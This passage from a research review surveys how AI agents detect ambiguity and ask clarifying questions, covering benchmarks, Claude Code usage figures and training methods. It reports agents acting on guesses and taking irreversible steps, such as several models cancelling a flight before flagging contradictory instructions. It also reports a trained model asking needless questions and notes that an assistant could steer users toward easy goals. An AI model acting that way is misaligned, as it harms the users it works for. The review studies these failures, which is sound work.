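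The 47% is an average over three kinds of task. Without a user, Opus passed 14% of tasks with outcome-critical gaps, 73% of those with divergent gaps and 90% of those with benign gaps. Pu and colleagues chose to make these kinds 50%, 30% and 20% of the set. With a mix of 10%, 30% and 60%, the same pass rates would have averaged 77% without a user and 90% with one. LHAW gives no evidence about which mix is closer to real requests.

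LHAW may be too easy in one respect. Its final version only deletes details, but people in a hurry often use vague phrases such as "the file" instead. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with such phrases. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash passed 19% of tasks with vague phrases and 30% with deletions. They suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to guess confidently, whereas a deletion can make it obvious that something is missing.

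The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models, or for comparing one model with and without a simulated user, than for predicting how often an assistant will fail in a real office.

### Noticing the gap without a hint

An assistant in normal use gets no warning that a request is incomplete. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested agents with and without such a warning. Their test, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, which an agent can answer only by searching the web in several steps. They took questions with one answer and replaced distinguishing details with ones that several candidates share. For example, a question about a director's 1994 film might become one about a film she made in the 1990s. Other changes left unclear which version or ranking criterion was meant, or introduced a factual error. The questions contain 463 of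 these ambiguities and errors, about two each, and the simulated user has a clue that resolves each one.

When an agent guesses at missing information midway through a search, a wrong guess affects every later step. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 57% of the steps but answered only 39.8% of the questions correctly.

Without a hint, the best of the 11 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of tasks correctly and asked 0.84 questions per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 40.8%, and Qwen3.6-Max was last with 12.3%. Ambiguity explains only part of the shortfall, because the searching was also difficult. Without the ambiguity, Doubao scored 71.4% and Gemini 81.0%.

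A reminder that queries might be ambiguous made the models notice more of the gaps, but average accuracy over ten models rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini gained 12 points. Opus asked nearly twice as many questions and became slightly less accurate, at 38.9%. Adding "ask if anything is unclear" to an assistant's instructions may therefore not help much.

Tao and colleagues also compared how the models handled ambiguous points. Models that searched and then asked got past them 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after little searching and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Tao and colleagues infer that the models that kept searching had often seen several candidates but did not ask about them. This is plausible, but the models chose when to search and may have searched most at the hardest points. The 93.4% also depends on the prepared clues,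 since the researchers had checked that each one would resolve the ambiguity.

How often a model asked questions was a poor guide to how useful they were. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but nearly 90% of them got it past the obstacle, compared with about 61% for MiniMax-M2.7, which asked 0.61 questions per task.

Models noticed factual errors in a request more easily than missing criteria or multiple matching candidates. An error conflicts with the search results, while a page about the wrong candidate looks fine to the agent. Most office requests are more like the second case. If a supplier sent two quarterly reviews and the assistant opens the older one, nothing in the document will look wrong.

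Ambig-SWE mixed full and shortened reports at random, so that asking about everything would not pay. When told only that they could ask if something was unclear, the models mostly did badly:

| Model | Missed a shortened report | Asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% |

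Stronger encouragement to ask cut Sonnet 4's misses to 18% without leading it to ask more unnecessary questions. The same encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, while Qwen still never asked. GPT-4o had removed more code and error messages than people usually leave out of incomplete reports, so the gaps should have been easy to spot. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

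A model might not ask for clarification because it doesn't detect the ambiguity, or because it detects it and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these explanations using 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They put the questions to ten older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, and separately asked the same models whether each question was ambiguous.

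Most of the models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous. When they were simply asked to answer, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models asked for clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models can often detect ambiguity without showing it in their responses, and they suspect that training rewards a confident answer more than an admission of doubt.

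"Know" may be too strong, because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that called everything ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, classifying about 90% of clear questions correctly but only 15% to 27% of ambiguous ones. Answering is also a reasonable response to some of these questions. The study counts a reply that names all three actresses as a direct answer, but that reply helps the person more than a question would.

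Su and Cardie's result about context matters more for office assistants. When they added relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately and asked even fewer clarifying questions, whether or not the original question was ambiguous. When the models had to judge whether a question was ambiguous, the passages made them better at recognising clear questions but, on the whole, no better at recognising ambiguous ones. The models seem to have treated the passages as a sign that an answer was available. An assistant with access to a full mailbox could make the same mistake by finding the supplier's file and proceeding as if it showed what the summary was for.

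People also act on ambiguous instructions without asking about them. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares human and model behaviour in recorded dialogues from a joint task, where instructions included phrases like "that but on the other side". The human participants rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase meant and mostly acted on an assumption, while language models sometimes asked. When both sides can see the work during a conversation, someone may soon notice a wrong assumption, but an agent that works alone for an hour doesn't get that correction.

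### Asking less, and holding back

A test that counts only completed tasks rewards constant questions. GPT-5.2 shows the problem: its many questions brought some of LHAW's largest gains, but it gained less per question than the other models on MCP-Atlas, and the reviewing model judged 38% of its attempts with questions to contain unnecessary ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), another test from Scale AI, builds the trade-off into its score. Its gaps, which people have checked, come to light only as the agent works. The score combines precision $P$, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

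$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a task has three gaps, an agent that finds all of them with ten questions scores 0.46, while one that asks a single good question and guesses the rest scores 0.50. An agent can't score well by asking about everything or by hardly asking at all. But the formula gives a question about a font the same weight as a question about deleting files, although the rule for when to ask would treat them very differently.

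Pu and colleagues tested whether an agent takes the user's time into account. In 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks, they varied one sentence in Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. The model asked 266 questions when the instructions described a user sitting and waiting to help, 186 when they gave no description of the user, and 124 when they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure.

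With the executive, it mostly dropped the less useful questions. The 124 questions it asked her raised its partial-credit score by 16.7 points, or about 0.13 each. The extra 142 questions it asked the waiting user added another 8.9 points, or 0.06 each. It asked most often about outcome-critical gaps for the waiting user (0.99 questions per attempt) and least often about benign gaps for the executive (0.22). This is roughly the right behavior under decision theory when interruptions become more burdensome. However, the executive lost about a third of the benefit, and LHAW assigns no value to her time, so its results can't show whether asking her fewer questions was better overall.

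Agents should weigh the stakes of a wrong action as much as the burden of asking a question, but the evidence that they do is less encouraging. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, a single change to the request, the environment or the tools means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit only for handling both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't expect more than 25%.

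The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4% and GPT-5.5 at 52.5%. Gemini and Opus reached almost the same score in different ways. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 65.4% of the others, while Opus scored 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus's greater restraint matters more when an action is hard to undo, such as sending an email rather than drafting one.

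On average, models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only involved providing information. A careful person would want to be surer before deleting a file than before writing a report, but the models showed no sign of this extra caution. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which was too late for a question to prevent the cancellation.

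In 74% of the failures where the reason to hold back appeared only during the work, the agent had already received the relevant information from a tool and carried on. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with only 28% of pairs right. In the supplier example, the vote might be about renewal according to an agenda but about replacement according to an email.

Getting better at tasks did not reliably make models better at holding back. Across the pairs, a model that completed the task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back when it should. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more often than earlier ones. However, the Gemini comparison is between a Flash model and a Pro model, so the difference could be due to size rather than release date. The GPT-5 models got better at acting but worse at holding back.

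AgentAbstain measures something broader than clarification, because an agent gets as much credit for refusing as for asking a question, and it receives no answer in either case. Language models generated the tasks and judged the agents' replies. Three people each checked a sample of 100 pairs and considered 94% to 98% of them well designed.

### Questions and interruptions in real use

Anthropic published figures in February 2026 on how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. According to CFA UK, on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. So models can ask fairly often in a product designed for it, even though they hardly ever ask in some tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 11% on SWE-Bench Pro may depend heavily on the software around the model.

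The comparison does not show that the questions were good. Nobody knows what was missing from those requests, so the comparison counts a needless question the same as a crucial one. Interruptions are also ambiguous, since a user may step in because the agent has misunderstood her or because she has thought of something to add. If she notices a mistake only the next day, the count of interruptions misses it.

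New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. jc-aiwiki reports that the interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%, as users gained experience. Experienced users apparently rely less on checking every step and more on watching and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that settings may explain part of the change, because Claude Code asks for approval of each action until the user turns this off.

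In real coding work, Claude Code's reasons for stopping differ from the missing details that the tests are built around. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). In LHAW, asking about approaches would usually not help the agent, because the simulated user answers only about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement.

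### What a simulated user leaves out

A simulated user answers at once and patiently, however many questions the agent asks. Even the busy executive would have done so, because she existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. In LHAW, nearly all of GPT-5.2's attempts with questions had at least one badly formed question, usually because it packed several into one message. The simulated user could answer every part, but a real executive might answer only the first or write "whatever you think is best". She might also prefer three questions in one message to three interruptions, so it isn't clear that combining questions is a fault.

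Simulated users also have more information than real people would, because they are given the complete request, which contains exactly what the grader will check. The business students in Bond and colleagues' studies could list fewer than half of the objectives they later recognised. If people could supply only half of what LHAW's simulated user supplied, and the benefit shrank in proportion, Opus's score would have risen from 47% to about 62%, instead of to 78%.

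Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried to keep their simulated user's knowledge realistic by having it say it didn't have any information missing from the original report. But they also told it which files the agent needed to change, which someone reporting a fault often can't know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60% of the problems when it asked for those locations and 38% when it didn't. It rarely asked, and the problems in the two groups may have differed, so giving the user the locations inflates the overall result only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones.

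In other ways, simulated users know too little. The woman who asked for a summary could tell the assistant which colleague opposes the contract, or choose between two outlines, even if her instructions never mentioned either. LHAW's simulated user could do neither, so for some questions the test understates how useful asking is.

The simulated user's wishes also stay fixed throughout the task, whatever the agent shows the user. Real users in CoTrace's logs, by contrast, often added requirements after reading a draft. DiscoBench leaves out preferences altogether, as Tao and colleagues note. Such tests favour an agent that collects every missing detail before it starts. They give no credit for showing the woman a rough half page early on, when she might notice that it skips the penalty clause.

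Simulated users speak only when the agent asks them something. Gemini 3 Flash never asked about its coding tasks, so it worked through each one on its first guess about what the user wanted. An experienced Claude Code user watching the same work might have stopped it as soon as it got a file wrong.

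## Training models to ask useful questions

An assistant that acts on its first guess without asking may be doing what its training rewarded. Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses ratings of a model's replies to make highly rated replies more likely. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that RLHF mostly rates each reply by itself, before anyone knows how the conversation will turn out.

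Suppose a rater who doesn't know what a summary is for compares two replies to "summarise this report". A plausible half-page summary might get 7 out of 10, and "What do you need it for?" might get 3, because it contains no summary. Training on these ratings teaches the model to write the half page. But suppose half of the people who ask would rate that half page 10, because it suits their purpose, and the rest would rate it 4. Answering at once still scores 7 on average. Asking first leads to a summary that scores 10, minus a point for the delay, so the question is the better reply.

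Wu and colleagues show the same reversal in an exchange where a simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, wrote one that also put everything in lower case and deleted common words, although the user hadn't requested either. A version trained with their method asked about such choices first, and its final code passed every test. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the original model's reply higher. A score for correct code gave both replies zero, since one was wrong and the other contained no code. Only a reward that accounted for several future turns clearly favoured the question.

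### Rating the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM builds this lookahead into training. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal and continues the conversation, and the reply earns the average score of the conversations it leads to:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h,m,f\mid g)\big],\qquad R=S+J-\min(\lambda T,1)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $f$ a simulated continuation and $g$ the user's goal. $S$ is how well the final result meets the goal, $J$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and $\lambda T$ is a penalty for length. There is no separate reward for asking a question, but a question is rewarded if the answer improves the final result. Simulating whole conversations takes a lot of compute, so the method simulates only a few turns ahead, and two turns worked well.

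Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original Llama and with the same Llama under a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The reported average improvement over the better baseline is 18.5% in relative terms, with absolute gains between 1.8 and 4 points. A language model also rated the trained version's conversations as 46% more interactive, but the training had directly rewarded high scores on a similar rating, so this is weaker evidence that the training helped.

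After training on code, the model also asked more clarifying questions in a different task, answering questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original Llama, and on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. It had become better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it also asked for clarification needlessly much more often.

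### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

When CollabLLM gets a good result after asking two questions, its reward does not show which question helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a training method that addresses this problem. In the paper's example, a user asks about a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the question. If it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year.

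CIGAsk's first reward measures how much the user's reply helps. A copy of the model, frozen before this stage of training, estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the reply:

$$\mathrm{IG}=\log P(y^*\mid\text{with the reply})-\log P(y^*\mid\text{without it})$$

If the user's reply of "2019" raises the probability of the right figure from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the user only repeats the question and the probability stays at 0.4, the gain is zero. Because the reward depends on the final answer, a question that distinguishes between two readings with the same answer gets no reward.

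The second reward covers the decision to ask, and relies on labels marking each training question as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for answering it outright. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gets nothing extra for answering one. In addition to these two rewards, the model receives one for the accuracy of its final answer.

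Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model from 2024, using GPT-4o to simulate the user. They tested it on 1,952 questions about financial reports. F1 measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Method, all with Qwen2.5-7B | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
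| Prompt: always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt: choose whether to ask | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

When the prompt let the model decide whether to ask for clarification, it asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. The two special rewards explain only part of CIGAsk's gain over prompting, because CIGAsk starts from the model trained on example conversations. That model reached 0.683 after further training that rewarded only the final answer, so the two rewards account for the rise from 0.683 to 0.795.

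With only the bonus for asking at the right time removed, the model asked for clarification on just 17% of the ambiguous questions. With only the information reward removed, it still asked on 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

Even the full method asked too often, requesting clarification on 26% of the clear questions. Only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so roughly six in ten of the model's requests were unnecessary. After the same training, Gemma-2-9B requested clarification on only 3% of the clear questions, with an F1 of 0.774. How selective a trained model becomes therefore depends a good deal on the model it starts from. The method also applies the same penalty for a needless request in every task, although the value of information depends on how serious a mistake would be.

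### Which missing details matter

Financial questions usually lack one detail, such as the year, but a bug report may lack several, and the person who filed it may not know all of them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing details to ask for. They used GPT-5 to remove different kinds of information from 500 real bug reports, and gave 700 of the shortened versions to a coding agent built on Seed OSS 36B. The agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

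They used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, to divide this effect among the kinds of information. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the contributors could be added. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of faults without the error message or the software version, 40% with only the message, 26% with only the version and 50% with both. The message adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its share is 22. The version adds 6 or 10, so its share is 8. The two shares add up to the full 30-point gain.

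Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied this to statistical models that predicted the agent's success from the kinds of information present. Error information, such as the message shown when a program crashes, accounted for 34% of the total, followed by implementation details (18%), the software version and environment (16%), steps to reproduce the fault (14%), expected behaviour (11%) and external references (7%). The margins of error overlap, so only the rough order is informative.

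The paper argues that the information people omit most often isn't necessarily the most important. The evidence is shaky, because the paper's table lists error information as missing from 65% of very incomplete reports and expected behaviour as missing from 33%, while the text reverses these figures.

Expected behaviour, the closest of the six to a goal, ranks fifth. This makes sense for software faults, since an error message often implies what should have happened. But a supplier review doesn't show why someone wants it summarised, so purpose might well rank near the top in an office version of this experiment.

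The researchers then compared questions that users could answer with ones they could not, counting a question as answerable only if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to request something the user could see or do, to ask for an exact value, and to cover little at once. For example, "Share the stack trace" asks for something the user can copy from the screen, while "What is the middleware execution order?" asks about the inside of the program. Only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable by this standard. The standard is strict, because a user who could look up her Python version in ten seconds still counts as unable to answer if she left it out of the report.

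As models asked more questions, a smaller share of the questions could be answered, and the agent's success levelled off. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that useless exchanges clutter the material the agent works from, offsetting what it gains from the extra questions.

They used these findings to train an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI. Its reward favours questions that the report hasn't already answered, that differ from one another and from the model's stock questions, that the user can answer, and that concern the kinds of information with high Shapley values. They tested it on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 as the simulated user:

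| Who asked | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, full report given | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three reports, so its main advantage is that it needs fewer questions. About 26% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, success dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so something else probably contributed to the drop in success.

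### Using uncertainty to trigger a question

Two other methods use the model's own uncertainty, one during training and the other while the agent is running. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, to monitor an agent in simulated customer service. After each of the agent's actions, the small model either asks the customer a question or stays silent. The reward for a question is how much the customer's answer raises the probability that the small model assigns to a written description of the customer's true goal. Silence earns zero, so a question that lowers this probability earns less than staying silent. After training, the model doesn't use a threshold to decide when to ask, because it has learned when a question is likely to help.

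Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3% with the trained questioner, which asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. For some of these agents, the modest gain may be close to the most that questions could achieve. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without help, 17.8% with the trained questioner and 18% when it had the customer's full goal from the start, so most of its failures had a cause other than a missing goal.

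Deng and colleagues reward information about the goal, whereas CIGAsk rewards information about the answer. Their method can reward learning a detail of the goal that doesn't affect what the agent should do. They also estimate the probabilities with the questioner's current weights. When Li and colleagues tried this in CIGAsk instead of using a frozen copy, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607. Deng and colleagues report steady training without a frozen copy, so the problem may depend on the task or on the rest of the training method.

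*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes a method that uses no training. Before every action, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how incomplete the request seems, and it must ask a question if the rating is 0.5 or more. It rates its confidence in the action separately, since a clear request can still be hard to carry out. Matsnev tested GPT-5.1 and four other models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed.

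The agents were much better at identifying incomplete requests with the separate rating than with a prompt that asked for a single confidence rating. Averaged over the five models, the combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.18 to 0.46 in shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 in the household tasks. But the agents completed about the same share of shopping tasks (10.3%, up from 10.0%) and fewer household tasks (37%, down from 41%), even though asking about an incomplete request revealed the full one. The household decline came from one model, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, and the other four improved slightly on average.

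Across these and three standard tests, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found that agents that failed only with the longer prompt often spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete. They were also consistently more confident in their actions than their success rate justified, which is a reason to distrust any fixed confidence cut-off. Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to make this judgement, as Deng and colleagues and the CIGAsk researchers do.

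### Goals that are still forming

CollabLLM's simulated user has a target article from the start, and CIGAsk needs the correct answer before it can reward a question. Both methods treat the goal as fixed and train the model to recover it. But the woman with Thursday's vote might want a neutral summary at first, then decide after seeing a draft that she needs the case against renewal. CollabLLM would still score the result against the neutral version, so training would penalise the conversation that changed her mind.

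*DiscoverLLM* (2026) does not assume that the user starts with a fixed goal. Its simulated user is based on psychological theories of how people find out what they want by acting, and the model is rewarded for how far it helps this user form an intent. Someone who is still working out what they want may find two opening paragraphs to react to more useful than the question "Should it argue for or against renewal?" This approach is closer to what Jo and colleagues wanted when they objected that CollabLLM gives people too little help with thinking a task through.

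*DiscoverLLM* reports that its trained models improved intent discovery and satisfaction in three domains while making conversations more efficient, and that the gains extended to domains outside their training. But success is harder to define when the goal can change. A model that helps shape what someone wants could also steer them towards goals that are easy to satisfy, and a satisfaction rating would not reveal this. Chi and colleagues' experiment with resolutions suggests it would be worth checking some weeks later whether people still regard the resulting goal as their own.

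### From simulated users to people

Wu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that such training helps real users. They recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns with CollabLLM, the original Llama or the Llama prompted to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original Llama. The work took 10.4% less time than with the original and 15.6% less than with the prompted version, which one participant said asked the same questions over and over. Some 57% of CollabLLM's users rated their document between 9 and 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original.

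The benefit also appeared with real people, though it may have been smaller. In the simulated document task, the interactivity rating had doubled, from 46 to 92 out of 100. Among the participants, the share who found the assistant highly engaging rose from 43% to 64%. These are different measures, so the comparison is rough. The participants were also paid to write documents they had no further use for, and they judged the results themselves. They had to stay for eight turns, whereas someone preparing for a vote could give up after the second question.

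*DiscoverLLM* also reports that its gains held in a study with real users. The evidence for the other methods comes only from simulations, and CIGAsk shows how much the quality of the simulated answers matters. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user during training, F1 fell to 0.677 and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions. In a check of eight cases, the smaller simulated user's answer matched the intent it was supposed to have only once. A 7-billion-parameter user answered correctly in all eight, and training with it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o.

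Deng and colleagues warn that if a simulated user reveals the whole goal in reply to a vague question, the model learns that vague questions are enough. Their simulated user therefore discloses details only when asked about them specifically.

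## Planning tests with a hidden or changing goal

Deng and colleagues could reward a helpful question because they had a written description of the customer's true goal. Office work rarely comes with such a record, and two experts may disagree about whether a summary served its purpose. A planning problem always specifies a goal, along with a starting situation and a set of permitted actions. The goal is a condition that the final situation must meet, such as "block 3 is on block 4". The experimenter chooses the goal and hides it, so a computer can mark an inferred goal right or wrong. But these tests take place in small worlds with fixed rules, where the only possible goals are ones the experimenter has thought of.

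### Combining what someone does with what she says

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which a player wants one of four coloured gems. Locked doors block the way to many of them, and each door opens with a key of the same colour. A robot can help by fetching keys or unlocking doors, but it doesn't know which gem the player wants.

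In one problem, she asks for a red key when there are three. The researchers' system, CLIPS, works out for each gem how the player and the robot could best reach it together. It then asks how well her moves so far fit her part of that plan, and how likely someone with that plan would be to say what she said. A language model estimates the second probability. In simplified form,

$$P(g\mid a,u)\propto P(g)\,P(a\mid g)\,P(u\mid g)$$

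where $a$ stands for her actions and $u$ for her words. This is inverse planning with speech added as evidence. CLIPS concludes that she wants the yellow gem and brings the one red key that helps her reach it. A robot that only interpreted the sentence might have brought either of the others.

When CLIPS remains unsure, it picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the gems. In another problem, the player asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, and there are two. One leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks that one without needing to know which gem she wants. Similarly, a half page that puts the costs first might suit both a vote and a budget.

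CLIPS also has to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence, so it updates its estimate only on what she does. Otherwise, having stood still so far would suggest to it that she wanted a gem she could reach alone. An office assistant could easily make the same mistake by treating a proposal outline it had drafted on a guess as evidence that someone wanted a proposal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the same problems to 100 people in the US, each of whom judged 15 of the 30.

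| Who or what inferred the goal | Probability given to the true gem | Share of chosen help that was right | Share of the right help chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, actions and words | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with vision | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so her actions alone barely helped identify the gem. Adding them to her words raised the probability assigned to the true gem from 0.55 to 0.74. No method could reach 1, because some problems didn't contain enough information to identify the gem. CLIPS's estimates correlated at 0.93 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.85 for a typical participant.

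CLIPS had big advantages, though. It had the rules and a complete list of goals, and the simulated player used to test its help planned much as CLIPS assumes people do. GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, received only the last frame of an animation that the human participants watched in full. CLIPS also checks every possible goal in turn, which the researchers say stops working when there are too many.

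The researchers allowed the player only one request per game problem, because more information would have made the goal too easy to infer. So in this game, a single clarifying question would usually have replaced the whole calculation. CLIPS couldn't ask one, but this is one of the abilities the researchers would like to add.

### Keeping a written list of goals

For open-ended tasks, Ma and colleagues built GOOD, a program that talks with a person, writes down sets of goals the person might have, and keeps revising them. They tested it on grocery shopping and on a simulated household robot.

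In each round, GOOD either acts, for example by adding an item to the basket, or talks to the person. A language model then reads the latest exchange and proposes new sets of goals. To rank the sets, the program samples 30% of the possible pairs and has a language model judge which set in each pair is more likely. A win adds 2 to a set's win score $W$ and a loss adds 2 to its loss score $L$. If the model finds both sets likely, each gets 1 win point, and if it finds both unlikely, each gets 1 loss point. The estimated win rate is

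$$\frac{W+1}{W+L+2}$$

GOOD acts on a set of goals only when this rate reaches 0.85 and the estimate is stable enough, and it discards sets that lose too often. Three wins without a loss give a rate of 0.875, which is enough. A set with one loss needs about eight wins.

A simpler version skips the comparisons and has the language model pick the most likely set. An even earlier version, in Ma and colleagues' work on dialogue, ranked goals by how likely the user would be to say those words if they had each goal.

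The researchers compared GOOD with an agent that chose its actions from the full conversation without writing any goals down. Human raters scored the results against the profile of the person each agent was supposed to help. These are the scores out of 100 and the average running times with GPT-4.1 mini:

| Agent | Groceries | Household robot | Minutes, groceries | Minutes, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
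| Conversation only | 65.1 | 43.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| GOOD, comparing pairs | 74.8 | 63.5 | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| GOOD, picking directly | 76.8 | 61.9 | 7.7 | 16.5 |

An explicit list of goals therefore helped in some cases but not all, and it made the robot agent three to four times slower. With another model, o4-mini, the version that picks directly took 43 minutes on the grocery task, and a language model grading those runs scored it no better than the conversation-only agent. In the earlier version, human raters found no significant improvement over the conversation alone in either task.

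Some of the improvement may have little to do with understanding people. The conversation-only robot often got stuck repeating questions or pointless actions, and a written list of goals could help an agent move on even if the list was mediocre. The raters judged the groceries, not the list, so a bad basket could mean GOOD misunderstood the person or shopped badly. GPT-4o-mini played all the users, with only ten profiles for the grocery test and four for the robot test.

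Because the win rate compares candidates only with one another, GOOD can miss a goal that isn't on its list, such as the woman's complaint to the supplier. Ma and colleagues suggest that a person could read the list and correct it, but they haven't tested this.

### Working out what someone forgot to mention

People sometimes leave out a goal because they have the wrong idea of what the assistant will do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a banking chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account and she incurs overdraft fees.

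They turned this into 500 planning problems of five standard types. The person has four or five goals on average, but the assistant's list contains only about two of them. She also wrongly believes that two to four additional facts are true at the start, so her plan would not work. A language model receives her plan, the real starting situation, the one she imagines, the rules and the incomplete list of goals. It must name all her goals and no others.

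Suppose she wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and the robot to end up holding block 2, but the assistant's list has only the first. The model has to infer the other two from her plan.

In a second experiment, the models first wrote questions, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that had been given the true goals answered them. The table shows how often each model named every goal correctly when given the same prompt with and without these answers.

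| Type of problem | Gemma 4 26B, no answers | Gemma, with answers | Qwen3.5 27B, no answers | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Serving sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Exploring with rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Pointing satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped a lot with the blocks problems and hardly at all elsewhere, and Qwen did worse with the answers than without them on four of the five problem types. Some runs hit the time limit, so the two conditions cover slightly different problems, and small differences between them mean little. The researchers also tested Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B, but so many of those runs failed to finish that they support few conclusions. All four are fairly small open models, well behind the best systems of late 2026.

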